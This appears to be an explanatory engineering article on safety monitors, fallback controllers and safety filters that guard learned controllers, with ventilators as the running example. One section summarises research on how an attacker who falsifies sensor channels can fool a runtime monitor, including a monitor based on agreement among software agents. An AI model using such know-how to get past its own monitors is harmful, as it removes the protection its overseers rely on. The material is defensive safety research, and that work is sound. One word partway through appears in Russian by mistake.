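Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, but no amount of braking can save it. The *recoverable set* consists of the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits, and this car is outside it. For a car that brakes at a steady rate, the boundary follows from the stopping distance:

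**stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate)**

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 6.25 metres from 10 metres per second. A monitor that acted at a fixed distance would be too late for the fast car or too early for the slow one.

On a ventilator, the equivalent of braking is shutting off the flow. This takes a reaction time τ (tau), during which the gas keeps coming and the pressure rises by flow × τ / compliance. A state is therefore recoverable only if

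**pressure + flow × τ / compliance ≤ maximum pressure**

In the earlier stuck-valve example, with a flow of 1 litre per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds let the pressure rise by 4 cmH2O in the more compliant lung and by 20 in the stiff one. To keep the pressure from exceeding 40 cmH2O, the monitor would have to act at 36 cmH2O for the more compliant lung and at 20 for the stiff one.

Too little ventilation also has a point of no return. Suppose a patient's oxygen lasts 150 seconds without a breath, and a nurse needs 90 seconds to arrive and start squeezing a bag. The alarm has to sound within 60 seconds of the last breath. If it hasn't sounded by then, the patient may still have a normal oxygen reading but is already outside the recoverable set.

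### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies this idea with two controllers and a monitor that chooses between them. It came from work on industrial computing, not machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addressed factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt everything. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. But identical copies contain identical design errors, and voting also hinders upgrades. If only a minority of the computers run the new version, the others outvote it, and if a majority run it, a bug can bring the system down.

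They instead proposed using two controllers that may behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. They compared this to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which cannot fully replace the cabin's pressurised air but keeps the passengers alive. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

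Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. Another safeguard stops the program from adding, deleting or changing any item. If the list is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the items instead. A monitor usually can't check a control command this way, because there is no simple test of whether the command is correct. But it can test whether the fallback could still recover from the state that the command would produce. Sha's rule is to reject the command if the fallback could not recover, and otherwise to accept it without proof that it is correct.

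In each control cycle, a Simplex system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is in the fallback's recoverable set.
4. If it is, the command goes to the machine. If not, the fallback takes control.
5. Once the system is well inside the set again, the learned controller may resume.

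The system starts inside the set, and every command that the monitor accepts keeps it there. The fallback can also keep the system inside from any point in the set. As long as the prediction is accurate and the monitor's readings are right, the system therefore never leaves the set, whatever the learned controller proposes.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance and store it, or have the monitor simulate the fallback from each predicted state. A stored set is quick to check but hard to compute for a complicated system, and it often leaves out states that are recoverable. Simulation works better for complicated or changing systems, but its predictions become less reliable further into the future.

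Sha also lists three conditions for the simple part: faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers planned for. He cites the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. Under the main controller, the aircraft was supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary one could handle.

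*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The foundation models would help with perception and planning but would not control the machine directly.

### A pendulum with no safe off state

Nesti's team also tested a full Simplex design on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The pendulum is closer to a ventilator than the rover is, because the pole falls if the controller stops. A neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, kept the pole upright. The fallback was a standard linear controller.

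The team approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the four dimensions of the pendulum's state (two angles and their speeds). This gave an instability index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell to 0.1. Without this gap, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary, which engineers call *chattering*. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback rebalanced it, and the network then resumed.

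The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. The slowest took 3.98 milliseconds, nearly all of the 4-millisecond control cycle.

The design skipped the second step above, since the monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. A bad enough command could have moved the pole past recovery before the monitor reacted. The researchers acknowledged this risk but accepted it because computing time was limited, their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their tests. Those reasons may be adequate for a laboratory pendulum, but a medical device would need the prediction or a proof that no single command could move the system past recovery.

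### A delivery robot with deliberate faults

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much the prediction matters. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. They reversed the main controller's steering to make it fail, then counted how often the robot went past this limit before a fallback brought it back.

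They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the recoverable sets. The monitor looked one control cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Fallback interventions | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
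|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

(Totals over three arrangements of the fallbacks and three path curvatures.)

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot took longer to respond than the monitor predicted. The mathematical guarantee was valid only for the simulated robot. The team kept the real robot safe by adding a margin, found by trial, to the monitor's look-ahead. The longer look-ahead makes the fallback take over earlier, which leaves the main controller less freedom.

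The study's main proposal was to use several fallbacks. One drove the robot at up to 1 metre per second and could recover from more states, while the other drove it at up to 1.5 and recovered faster. In simulation, the main controller strayed an average of 0.44 metres before a fallback took over when both were available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 when each was used alone. On the real robot, all three violations at the 0.5-second look-ahead happened when both fallbacks were available. There were none in 86 interventions with only one. The team traced the violations to switches straight to the faster fallback during a recovery. An extra fallback lets the system recover from more states, but it also adds switches, each of which depends on another prediction.

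Finally, the researchers replaced the faulty controller with a neural network they had trained to imitate a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an outdoor track and never strayed more than 0.41 metres. A fallback activated about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting activations at the start and end of the route. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers three runs with no deliberate faults.

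The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. Calculating the recoverable set for one fallback in advance took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

### The safety filter

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or hands control to the fallback. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed:

**minimise (output − command)², subject to the output being safe**

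If the learned controller commands a flow of 3 litres per second and the safe maximum is 2.5, the filter reduces the command to 2.5. With one command and one limit, the filter only has to clamp the command to a range that changes with the state, but with several commands and limits it has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

The usual test of whether a command is safe uses a *control barrier function*. This is a measure of the remaining safety margin, written h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the simple form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, a command passes if

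**rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. A driver who eases off the accelerator as a wall gets closer, and is stationary on reaching it, follows the same rule.

For a ventilator with a pressure limit, the margin is the maximum pressure minus the current pressure. It shrinks at a rate of flow / compliance. If the designer sets α to 1/τ, where τ is the reaction time, the condition becomes

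**flow ≤ compliance × (maximum pressure − pressure) / τ**

This is the recoverable-set condition from earlier, rearranged to give the largest flow that is currently safe. At a pressure of 30 cmH2O, with a maximum of 40 cmH2O and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a lung with a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O can accept 50 × 10 / 0.2 = 2,500 mL, or 2.5 litres, per second. For a lung with a compliance of 10 mL/cmH2O, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

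The condition works in this form because flow changes the pressure immediately. A car's accelerator changes the car's speed first and its distance from the wall only as a result, so a filter for the car needs a more elaborate condition. A filter for a ventilator whose valve takes time to change the flow would need one too.

### When the filter has the wrong compliance

The filter needs a value for the patient's compliance, and that value may be wrong. Suppose it is set to 50 mL/cmH2O but the lung's actual compliance is 10 mL/cmH2O. At 30 cmH2O, the filter allows a flow of 2.5 litres per second. In the 0.2 seconds before it can react, the lung receives 500 mL, and the pressure rises by 500 / 10 = 50 cmH2O to 80 cmH2O. This is double the maximum, although the filter calculated correctly and no part failed.

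A relief valve doesn't have this weakness, because it responds only to the pressure. In this example the pressure passes 60 cmH2O after 0.12 seconds, so an electronic limiter set to that ceiling might act in time to keep it well below 80. The British spring valve wouldn't start to open until 80. A filter can prevent a high pressure, while a valve can only respond to one. But a ventilator with a filter still needs a valve, because the valve works even when the model of the patient is wrong.

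Designers can make the filter more tolerant of errors, for example by setting the compliance to the lowest plausible value. With a setting of 10, the filter would allow any patient at 30 cmH2O only 0.5 litres per second, a fifth of what a lung with a compliance of 50 could safely take. At 15 cmH2O it would still allow 1.25 litres per second, which is ample for an ordinary breath, so the patients it hinders are those who need high pressures.

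Another option is for the filter to let the system use less of the margin at a time. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this with a single number, s, the largest fraction of the margin that the system may use in one step. At s = 1, the filter can allow the system to use the whole margin in one step. As s approaches 0, the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. With s = 0.2 and steps of 0.2 seconds, the pressure in a lung that matches the filter's setting could rise from 30 to 32 cmH2O, then to 33.6, and so on towards 40. If the true compliance were a fifth of the setting, the first step would take the pressure to exactly 40. But at 30 cmH2O the filter would again allow only 0.5 litres per second. Either way, protecting against a fivefold error reduces the permitted flow by four-fifths.

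The ventilator can recover some of this flow by regularly measuring compliance, which is the volume of a breath divided by the plateau pressure minus PEEP. But each measurement comes from a past breath, and compliance might fall from 50 to 25 before the next one if the breathing tube slips too far down and gas reaches only one lung. The filter would then let the pressure reach 50.

Jäger and colleagues handled a similar problem by calculating a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. During driving, the monitor accepted only states that were recoverable at every curvature the robot might soon meet. A ventilator could do the same with compliance. If the estimate from recent breaths were between 30 and 50, the filter would use 30 and allow 1.5 litres per second. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to decide how far compliance might fall before the next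 measurement.

### Conflicting limits and unwanted resting points

Sometimes no command satisfies every safety condition, because the conditions conflict with each other or with what the machine can physically do. For example, with a PEEP of 5 cmH₂O and a maximum pressure of 40 cmH₂O, a stiff lung with a compliance of 10 mL/cmH₂O can receive at most 350 mL per breath. If another rule requires at least 400 mL, no command can satisfy both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts and gives ways to check in advance where a valid command exists, for systems that follow linear equations.

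A lung's condition can change after such a check, so a clinician should also decide in advance which limit the ventilator will relax if the limits conflict, because that is a medical question. Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller ready for when the filter finds no solution.

A filter can also cause problems in a controller that worked well without it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can make a system settle at an unwanted equilibrium, cycle endlessly or drift without limit. Suppose a faulty learned controller on a ventilator never stops commanding flow. The filter reduces the flow as the pressure approaches 40 cmH2O, and the pressure then stays there. This keeps the pressure within its limit, but the patient can't breathe out. The envelope therefore needs to limit time as well as pressure, for example with a timer outside the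 learned controller that opens the expiratory valve.

### Needless interventions and chattering

Every protective layer sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. The best-documented lesson on this comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16s. It predicts the path of an automatic recovery, and if that path comes too close to the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

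According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. This order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To decide how long the system should wait before intervening, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they chose to count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts with more than 1.5 seconds remaining.

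A monitor has many more chances to be wrong on a ventilator. At 20 breaths a minute, a patient receives 28,800 breaths a day, so a monitor that stepped in falsely on one breath in 10,000 would do so about three times a day. Nurses might come to ignore its alarms or widen its limits. Stepping in later should reduce false interventions, but the delivery robot's results suggest that only a небольшой delay may be safe. The robot stayed within its limit with a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds but occasionally exceeded it with 0.5 seconds.

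Experts disagree about whether Simplex or a filter chatters more. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with Simplex, where control jumps between two controllers, and say that a filter avoids it by making smooth adjustments. Jäger and colleagues say that filters chatter because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the safety condition on and off. Both can be right, since a filter's adjustments are smooth if its readings are smooth. In the ventilator example with a compliance of 50, an error of 1 cmH2O in the pressure reading changes the permitted flow by 0.25 litres per second, so a noisy sensor would make the valve jitter whenever the filter was active. Raising τ in the formula from 0.2 seconds to 1 second would cut both the jitter and the permitted flow to a fifth.

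The simplest way to limit repeated switching in Simplex is to leave a gap between the conditions for the fallback to take over and to hand back control, as on the pendulum. A designer can also latch the fallback, so that it stays in control for a set time or until a person releases it. Latching suits a ventilator's outer loop. If the learned controller set PEEP to 12 cmH2O and the fallback set it to 5, repeated switching would expose the lungs to repeated sudden drops in pressure, and a single such drop injured rats. However, with latching, one false alarm can leave the patient without the better controller for hours.

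### A fallback that is worse for the patient

Sha's medical example, a painkiller pump, is easier to make safe than a ventilator. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more painkiller, and too much could be lethal. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, but the pump can withhold the dose, which leaves the patient in pain but alive. A ventilator's fallback has to keep treating the patient, and it may do so badly.

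The inner-loop controller that Suo's team built has a natural fallback, because a monitor could switch off the neural network's correction and leave the PID controller running. The PID controller is simpler and easier to verify, but its best tuning depends on the lung. With the wrong tuning for the patient, it could follow the target pressure much less accurately than the network it replaced.

A fallback also needs to work quickly, because one that restores adequate breathing after ten minutes may be useless to a ventilated patient. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods for designing fallbacks because they don't set a deadline for recovery or try to maximise the range of states from which the fallback can recover. The paper's method does both, but it relies on linear approximations near a chosen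 operating point, and a patient's condition can move far from any such point.

In the outer loop, the fallback is usually the clinician's earlier settings, and the better the learned controller works, the less reason anyone has to update them. It is safer to have a clinician review these settings at fixed intervals, as if the learned controller were about to fail, than to have the monitor update them by copying the controller's recent choices. Copying would carry any gradual error by the controller into the fallback.

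Taking over is therefore justified only if the fallback is likely to do less harm than the learned controller from the patient's current state. Similarly, the F-16 system does not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. A ventilator's monitor could check the fallback settings against the patient's latest measurements and, if the settings no longer fit, call someone to the bedside while the patient is still stable.

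## How independent must the safety layer be?

A relief valve or backup controller is useful only if it keeps working when a fault disables the main controller. ISO, like AAMI, requires that no single fault disable both a ventilation control function and its protection device, or let the loss of control go undetected. A control function and its alarm may therefore fail together if something else reveals the failure.

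ISO's explanatory annex describes the kind of design the rule excludes, in which a monitoring device also controls an actuator. If that device fails, the actuator malfunctions and nothing reports it.

Two layers can share a power supply, a sensor or a processor. They can also share code, designers or a mistaken assumption about the patient, none of which would appear on a circuit diagram.

### What an outside safeguard earns the designer

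IEC 62304 sorts medical software by the harm it could still cause once safeguards outside the software have acted. Class A software cannot create an unacceptable risk, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Ventilation control software falls in class C unless it has an independent outside safeguard. For class C software, the manufacturer must write and check a detailed design for every software unit.

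A neural network fits class C badly. An engineer can document the code that runs the network, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody designed individually. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to put an outside safeguard around a learned controller and argue for a lower class.

That argument has to cover every hazard. A relief valve does not protect against a controller that delivers too little gas. The software would probably stay in class C unless another safeguard, such as a separate computer that starts timed breaths, covered that hazard. IEC 62304 accepts an independent software system as a safeguard, but that software needs its own safety class.

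### How a shared fault changes the risk

Suppose the breathing control has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a fault that over-inflates the lungs, and the protection device is out of action 1 time in 100. If the two have nothing in common, the chance that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million per day. But some control faults may also disable the protection. Engineers call the share that do so the beta factor, β:

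**daily risk = control fault rate × (β + (1 − β) × chance that the protection is unavailable)**

With a β of 5%, the risk is 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about six in a million. This is about six times the risk with independent layers, even though 95% of control faults do not affect the protection.

| Control faults that also disable the protection | Risk if protection is otherwise unavailable 1 time in 100 | Risk if it is otherwise unavailable 1 time in 1,000 |
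|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

(Risks are per million days of use.)

Once the layers share a fault, a more dependable protection device helps very little. In the 5% row, a device ten times as dependable lowers the risk by only about 14%, while reducing β from 5% to 1% lowers it by two-thirds. Across 10,000 ventilators in daily use, both layers would fail about 4 times a year if they were independent, compared with about 22 times at a β of 5%.

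Engineers can estimate β for valves and sensors from service records and checklists of what the parts have in common. Learned controllers and their monitors have little comparable history, so any figure for them is closer to a guess.

### Power, sensors and processors

A shared power supply is the easiest dependency to find. In the Philips V60, one power fluctuation could shut down both the ventilator and its backup alarm. Separate supplies may not be enough if the parts sit close together, as the leaking supercapacitor in the Astral recall showed. A gas pipeline failure could stop every ventilator in an intensive care unit at once, including any spares that depend on the same pipeline. ISO's rule about losing one gas supply addresses this danger.

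If the controller and the safety cut-off share a sensor, a sensor fault causes errors in the same direction in both. Suppose a pressure sensor reads 30% too low. A controller aiming for 25 cmH2O stops at an actual pressure of about 36, and a cut-off set to 40 cmH2O acts only at about 57. A cut-off with its own working sensor would act at 40.

ISO expects that ventilators that sample pressure at the patient's end will probably have a separate safety transducer on the inspiratory side. The two transducers should have separate sampling tubes, since a plug of water in a shared tube could affect both. If both transducers estimate the same airway pressure, the machine can regularly compare their readings. A monitor also needs to read the sensor directly, not a processed record. FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) describes breathing devices whose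 pressure statistics may be wrong in one mode because of a data-handling fault.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a powerful automatic function rely on one sensor. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false high readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a failure within seconds.

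Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree. That works because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A ventilator whose two pressure sensors disagree still has to deliver the next breath, so it needs a third source of information or a way to ventilate the patient that is safe whichever sensor is right.

If the safety layer runs on the controller's processor, a memory error or an endless loop in the controller can stop both. A watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts a processor when its regular signal stops, catches a complete freeze but not a program that keeps running with wrong values. Moving the safety layer to a second processor removes the dependence on a shared processor, but it adds another part that can fail, and the two processors still need a connection.

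ISO's annex is stricter about connections to outside control units than the clause it explains. Under the annex, a ventilator that loses contact with such a unit should keep running with its ventilation settings, safety settings and alarm limits unchanged. Alarms should alert staff at both the ventilator and the control unit. This protects the patient if the connection fails, but not from harmful commands sent over a working connection.

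### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), also relied on its control software for protection. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as large, because a filter on a rotating turntable absorbed much of the output. If the machine used that current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

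The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against such errors. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25. The Therac-25's computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position, so a software fault could affect both the control and the protection.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered X-ray mode by mistake, corrected it to electron mode and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. Such stops were common and had never caused more than inconvenience, so she resumed the treatment, and the machine stopped again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later.

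The dose display had therefore failed along with the beam control, and its low reading gave the operator a reason to continue. The second half of ISO's rule forbids this hidden loss of control. The FDA later noted that the program gave no warning when radiation exceeded what the dose sensors could measure, which would explain the low reading.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error involved in the Therac-25 deaths at Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured. Few accident records show the benefit of an independent safety layer so clearly, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

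However, the interlocks also hid the error, which nobody recognised in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's routines but lacked its hardware interlocks. A hard limit could hide a learned controller's mistakes in the same way. An absence of injuries may only show that the limit is working, so engineers need to record how often it acts.

In a formal safety analysis in 1983, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy. AECL did not justify the figure, and the analysis left out programming errors. Multiplying that figure by another layer's failure rate would have produced an even smaller number with no more evidence behind it.

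After the Therac-25 accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent safety mechanism against many possible hardware failures and software errors. But looking back after 30 years, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

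### Different programmers, same mistakes

One way to avoid shared code is to have separate teams write the controller and its backup. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases.

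Most of the programs were very reliable, and on average each failed in about 0.07% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On a few tests, eight of them failed together. Some cases were harder than others, and programmers who had not copied one another got the same ones wrong.

The programs in the experiment all did the same job, which is the weakest kind of diversity. A relief valve does a different and much simpler job than the controller, so the two are less likely to share a design error. A neural network controller and a neural network monitor trained on the same hospital records would be more like the students' programs. Both might be wrong about patients who rarely appear in the records, yet they would look independent in tests on common cases.

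Every copy of a program has the same errors. On 7 September 2026, BMC Medical, a Chinese manufacturer, announced a recall of 20,160 Luna G3 breathing machines. FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026) attributes the recall to a defect in one version of the firmware. According to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, the device showed an error message and shut down if high pressure, a high breathing rate and a high peak flow occurred together.

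A random fault in one machine doesn't make the same fault much more likely in another, but every machine with this firmware could shut down under the same conditions. A backup ventilator of the same model protects against a worn part, but a patient who triggered the firmware fault could trigger it again on the backup, because the conditions depend partly on the patient's breathing. The same applies to a learned controller that a manufacturer installs on thousands of ventilators.

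The recall is a clearer example of a shared fault than of the harm one can cause. BMC updated the devices in its US importer's warehouse in late 2024 but later found that up to 196 might have missed the update. It had received no complaints or reports of serious harm. The machines treat sleep apnoea, so most users could breathe without them, unlike a paralysed patient on a ventilator. In *BMC Medical Co., Ltd* (2026), a warning letter from May, the FDA criticised the company for not reporting the correction, a failure that delayed the public warning.

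### Shared beliefs about the patient

Two layers can have separate sensors, processors and designers and still rely on the same incorrect information. Clinicians usually choose tidal volume from predicted body weight, which they calculate from sex and height. A man 160 cm tall has a predicted weight of about 57 kg, but if someone enters his height as 180 cm, the machine calculates 75 kg.

If the wrong height is entered, a controller aiming for 6 mL/kg delivers 451 mL, which is 7.9 mL/kg for the actual patient. An independent limiter meant to stop breaths above 8 mL/kg would allow up to 601 mL, or 10.6 mL/kg for this patient, if it used the same height entry. No component is faulty, and both layers would pass a self-test. The limiter needs its own source for the height, or a cap in millilitres that a clinician sets separately.

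ISO's pressure ceiling is similarly dependent, because it follows the alarm limit. A learned controller that can change the alarm limit could raise the ceiling without touching the protection device. The controller should therefore have no way to change that limit.

A controller and its monitor can also share assumptions that come from a simulator. If engineers use the same simulator to train the controller and set the monitor's limits, neither will account for anything the simulator leaves out, such as wheel slip in the delivery robot's case. Setting the limits from separate physical tests would make the monitor less likely to repeat the controller's error.

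### When the measurements may be false

Extra sensors help only if enough of them are right. If one pressure sensor reads 20 cmH2O and another reads 60, a monitor can't determine which is wrong. With a third sensor, it can, provided at most one is wrong. With four sensors, two of which may be wrong, the readings can again split evenly, so tolerating two wrong sensors takes five.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) extends this reasoning to systems whose sensors measure different things. The paper considers a learned controller for a mobile phone network. A monitor must decide when to hand control to a verified fallback, but an attacker can falsify some of the monitor's measurements.

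Suppose the attacker controls *q* measurement channels. The monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting normal operation only if the channels left after removing any 2*q* would still determine the safety-relevant state. Otherwise, the attacker can falsify half of the 2*q* channels that distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one. The measurements then fit both states equally well, with *q* false channels in either case, so more computing power does not help.

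The proof uses a linear model and assumes that the learned controller can push the system into the hidden unsafe state. The condition is necessary for safety whether or not the measurements are noisy, but it is sufficient only when they are noise-free.

Al-Eryani tested the result on a simulated ring of six network cells. Six measurements came from phones, which an attacker could control, and others came from counters inside the base stations, which the attacker could not falsify. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate one false channel. With three, the monitor could determine the whole state from the counters alone, so all six phone measurements could be false. A monitor that did not know which channels to trust could have tolerated only two false channels with three counters.

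A few trusted sensors can therefore be more useful than many doubtful ones, but their placement matters. On this ring, two adjacent counters did better than two far apart. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a general rule, because another network could give the opposite result.

The monitor can also check only whether the system is safe, without tracking everything about it. The two-counter network could tolerate three false channels instead of one when safety depended on the total load rather than on every cell. A ventilator's pressure limiter has the same advantage because it needs the airway pressure but not a full model of the lungs.

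If there are too few trustworthy measurements, the monitor can assume the worst state that fits the evidence. In one simulated attack, this kept the system at or below 58% of its safety limit. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never intervened, and the system reached 53 times the limit. But the cautious monitor lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will. This may only reduce performance in a phone network, but on a ventilator it could leave the patient on a worse controller for hours, which is a reason to pay for the extra sensor.

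A monitor that reads only messages from the learned components has no trusted channel, so it cannot tolerate even one channel that an attacker controls. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored how well five software agents agreed with one another. All five accurately reported what they inferred from false data, and their agreement scores stayed acceptable while the system went far outside its limit.

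Accurate measurements are also not enough if the fallback is too weak. In another test, the attacker added real traffic to the network without falsifying anything. The monitor detected the problem and correctly switched to the fallback, which could handle two extra sessions per time step but not five.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Strict separation makes a safety layer cautious because the layer has less information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes relaxing this separation for self-driving cars. It starts from a Simplex design in which a learned system drives and a verified program detects obstacles with a laser scanner. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the verified program stops the car. But that program has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

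The proposal, published in May, lets the two layers send information to each other. The verified layer can report which limit the learned layer's plan would break and let the learned layer replan. If the new plan is also unsafe, the car brakes. Sending information from the verified layer to the learned one raises few concerns because the verified layer still checks the final plan.

Passing information the other way, from the learned system to the verified layer, is more controversial. The verified layer uses the learned system's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. Bansal and colleagues say that ISO 26262 and DO-178C, safety standards for road vehicles and aviation software, prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified information.

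They tested the lane information in simulation by making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 runs |
| Strict separation | No collisions, stopped every time | No collisions, finished 1 of 10 |
| Verified layer with lane information | No collisions, stopped every time | No collisions, finished 7 of 10 |

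The team tested messages from the verified layer to the learned one in a separate simulator. The car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough. They did not test messages in both directions together in one driving system.

The new design does much better in the next-lane test and keeps the original guarantee, which covers a failure of obstacle detection alone. But if lane detection fails at the same time, the verified layer may ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues show that the risk in this case is between the risk with strict separation and the risk with the learned system alone.

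They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on how faults spread. Suppose the lane and obstacle detectors have both failed. The lane fault causes an accident by itself 20% of the time, and the obstacle fault causes one 90% of the time if the safety layer doesn't guard against it. If the lane fault also misleads the verified layer half the time, the chance of an accident is 56%, compared with 20% under strict separation and 92% with no safety layer.

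How often both detectors fail together is therefore crucial. The proposal allows the safety layer to use a learned function only if that function and the one it guards do not depend on each other. It rules out functions that feed into the guarded one, because a single fault in such a function could mislead both layers. In the experiment, however, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and laser scanner. If the two tasks share an early processing stage, a fault in that stage could reach the verified layer through the lane information, and the paper's guarantee would not cover it.

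In its tests, the team also assumed that lane detection was correct, the sensors worked and obstacles did not move. The tests therefore show how much strict separation can reduce performance, but not how often sharing information would cause an accident.

A ventilator's safety filter could use a learned estimate of lung compliance to allow more flow than a cautious fixed limit would, when the patient's lungs can safely take it. But if the estimate and the controller were learned from the same data, both might be wrong for the same patient. A designer could let the estimate tighten the limit but never loosen it. This would keep the fixed limit's protection but lose most of the benefit of using an estimate, so measuring compliance directly may be simpler.

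### What the rules ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives advice rather than requirements. It covers learned safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It ranks uses of AI by their influence on safety. In the most demanding uses, AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. In the least demanding, AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

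A learned ventilator controller with a separate relief valve would fall between these two. The controller is not part of the valve, but its mistakes could make the valve open more often. If the controller causes ten times as many dangerous pressure rises, a valve that fails 1 time in 100 will let ten times as many through, even though it is physically separate from the controller.

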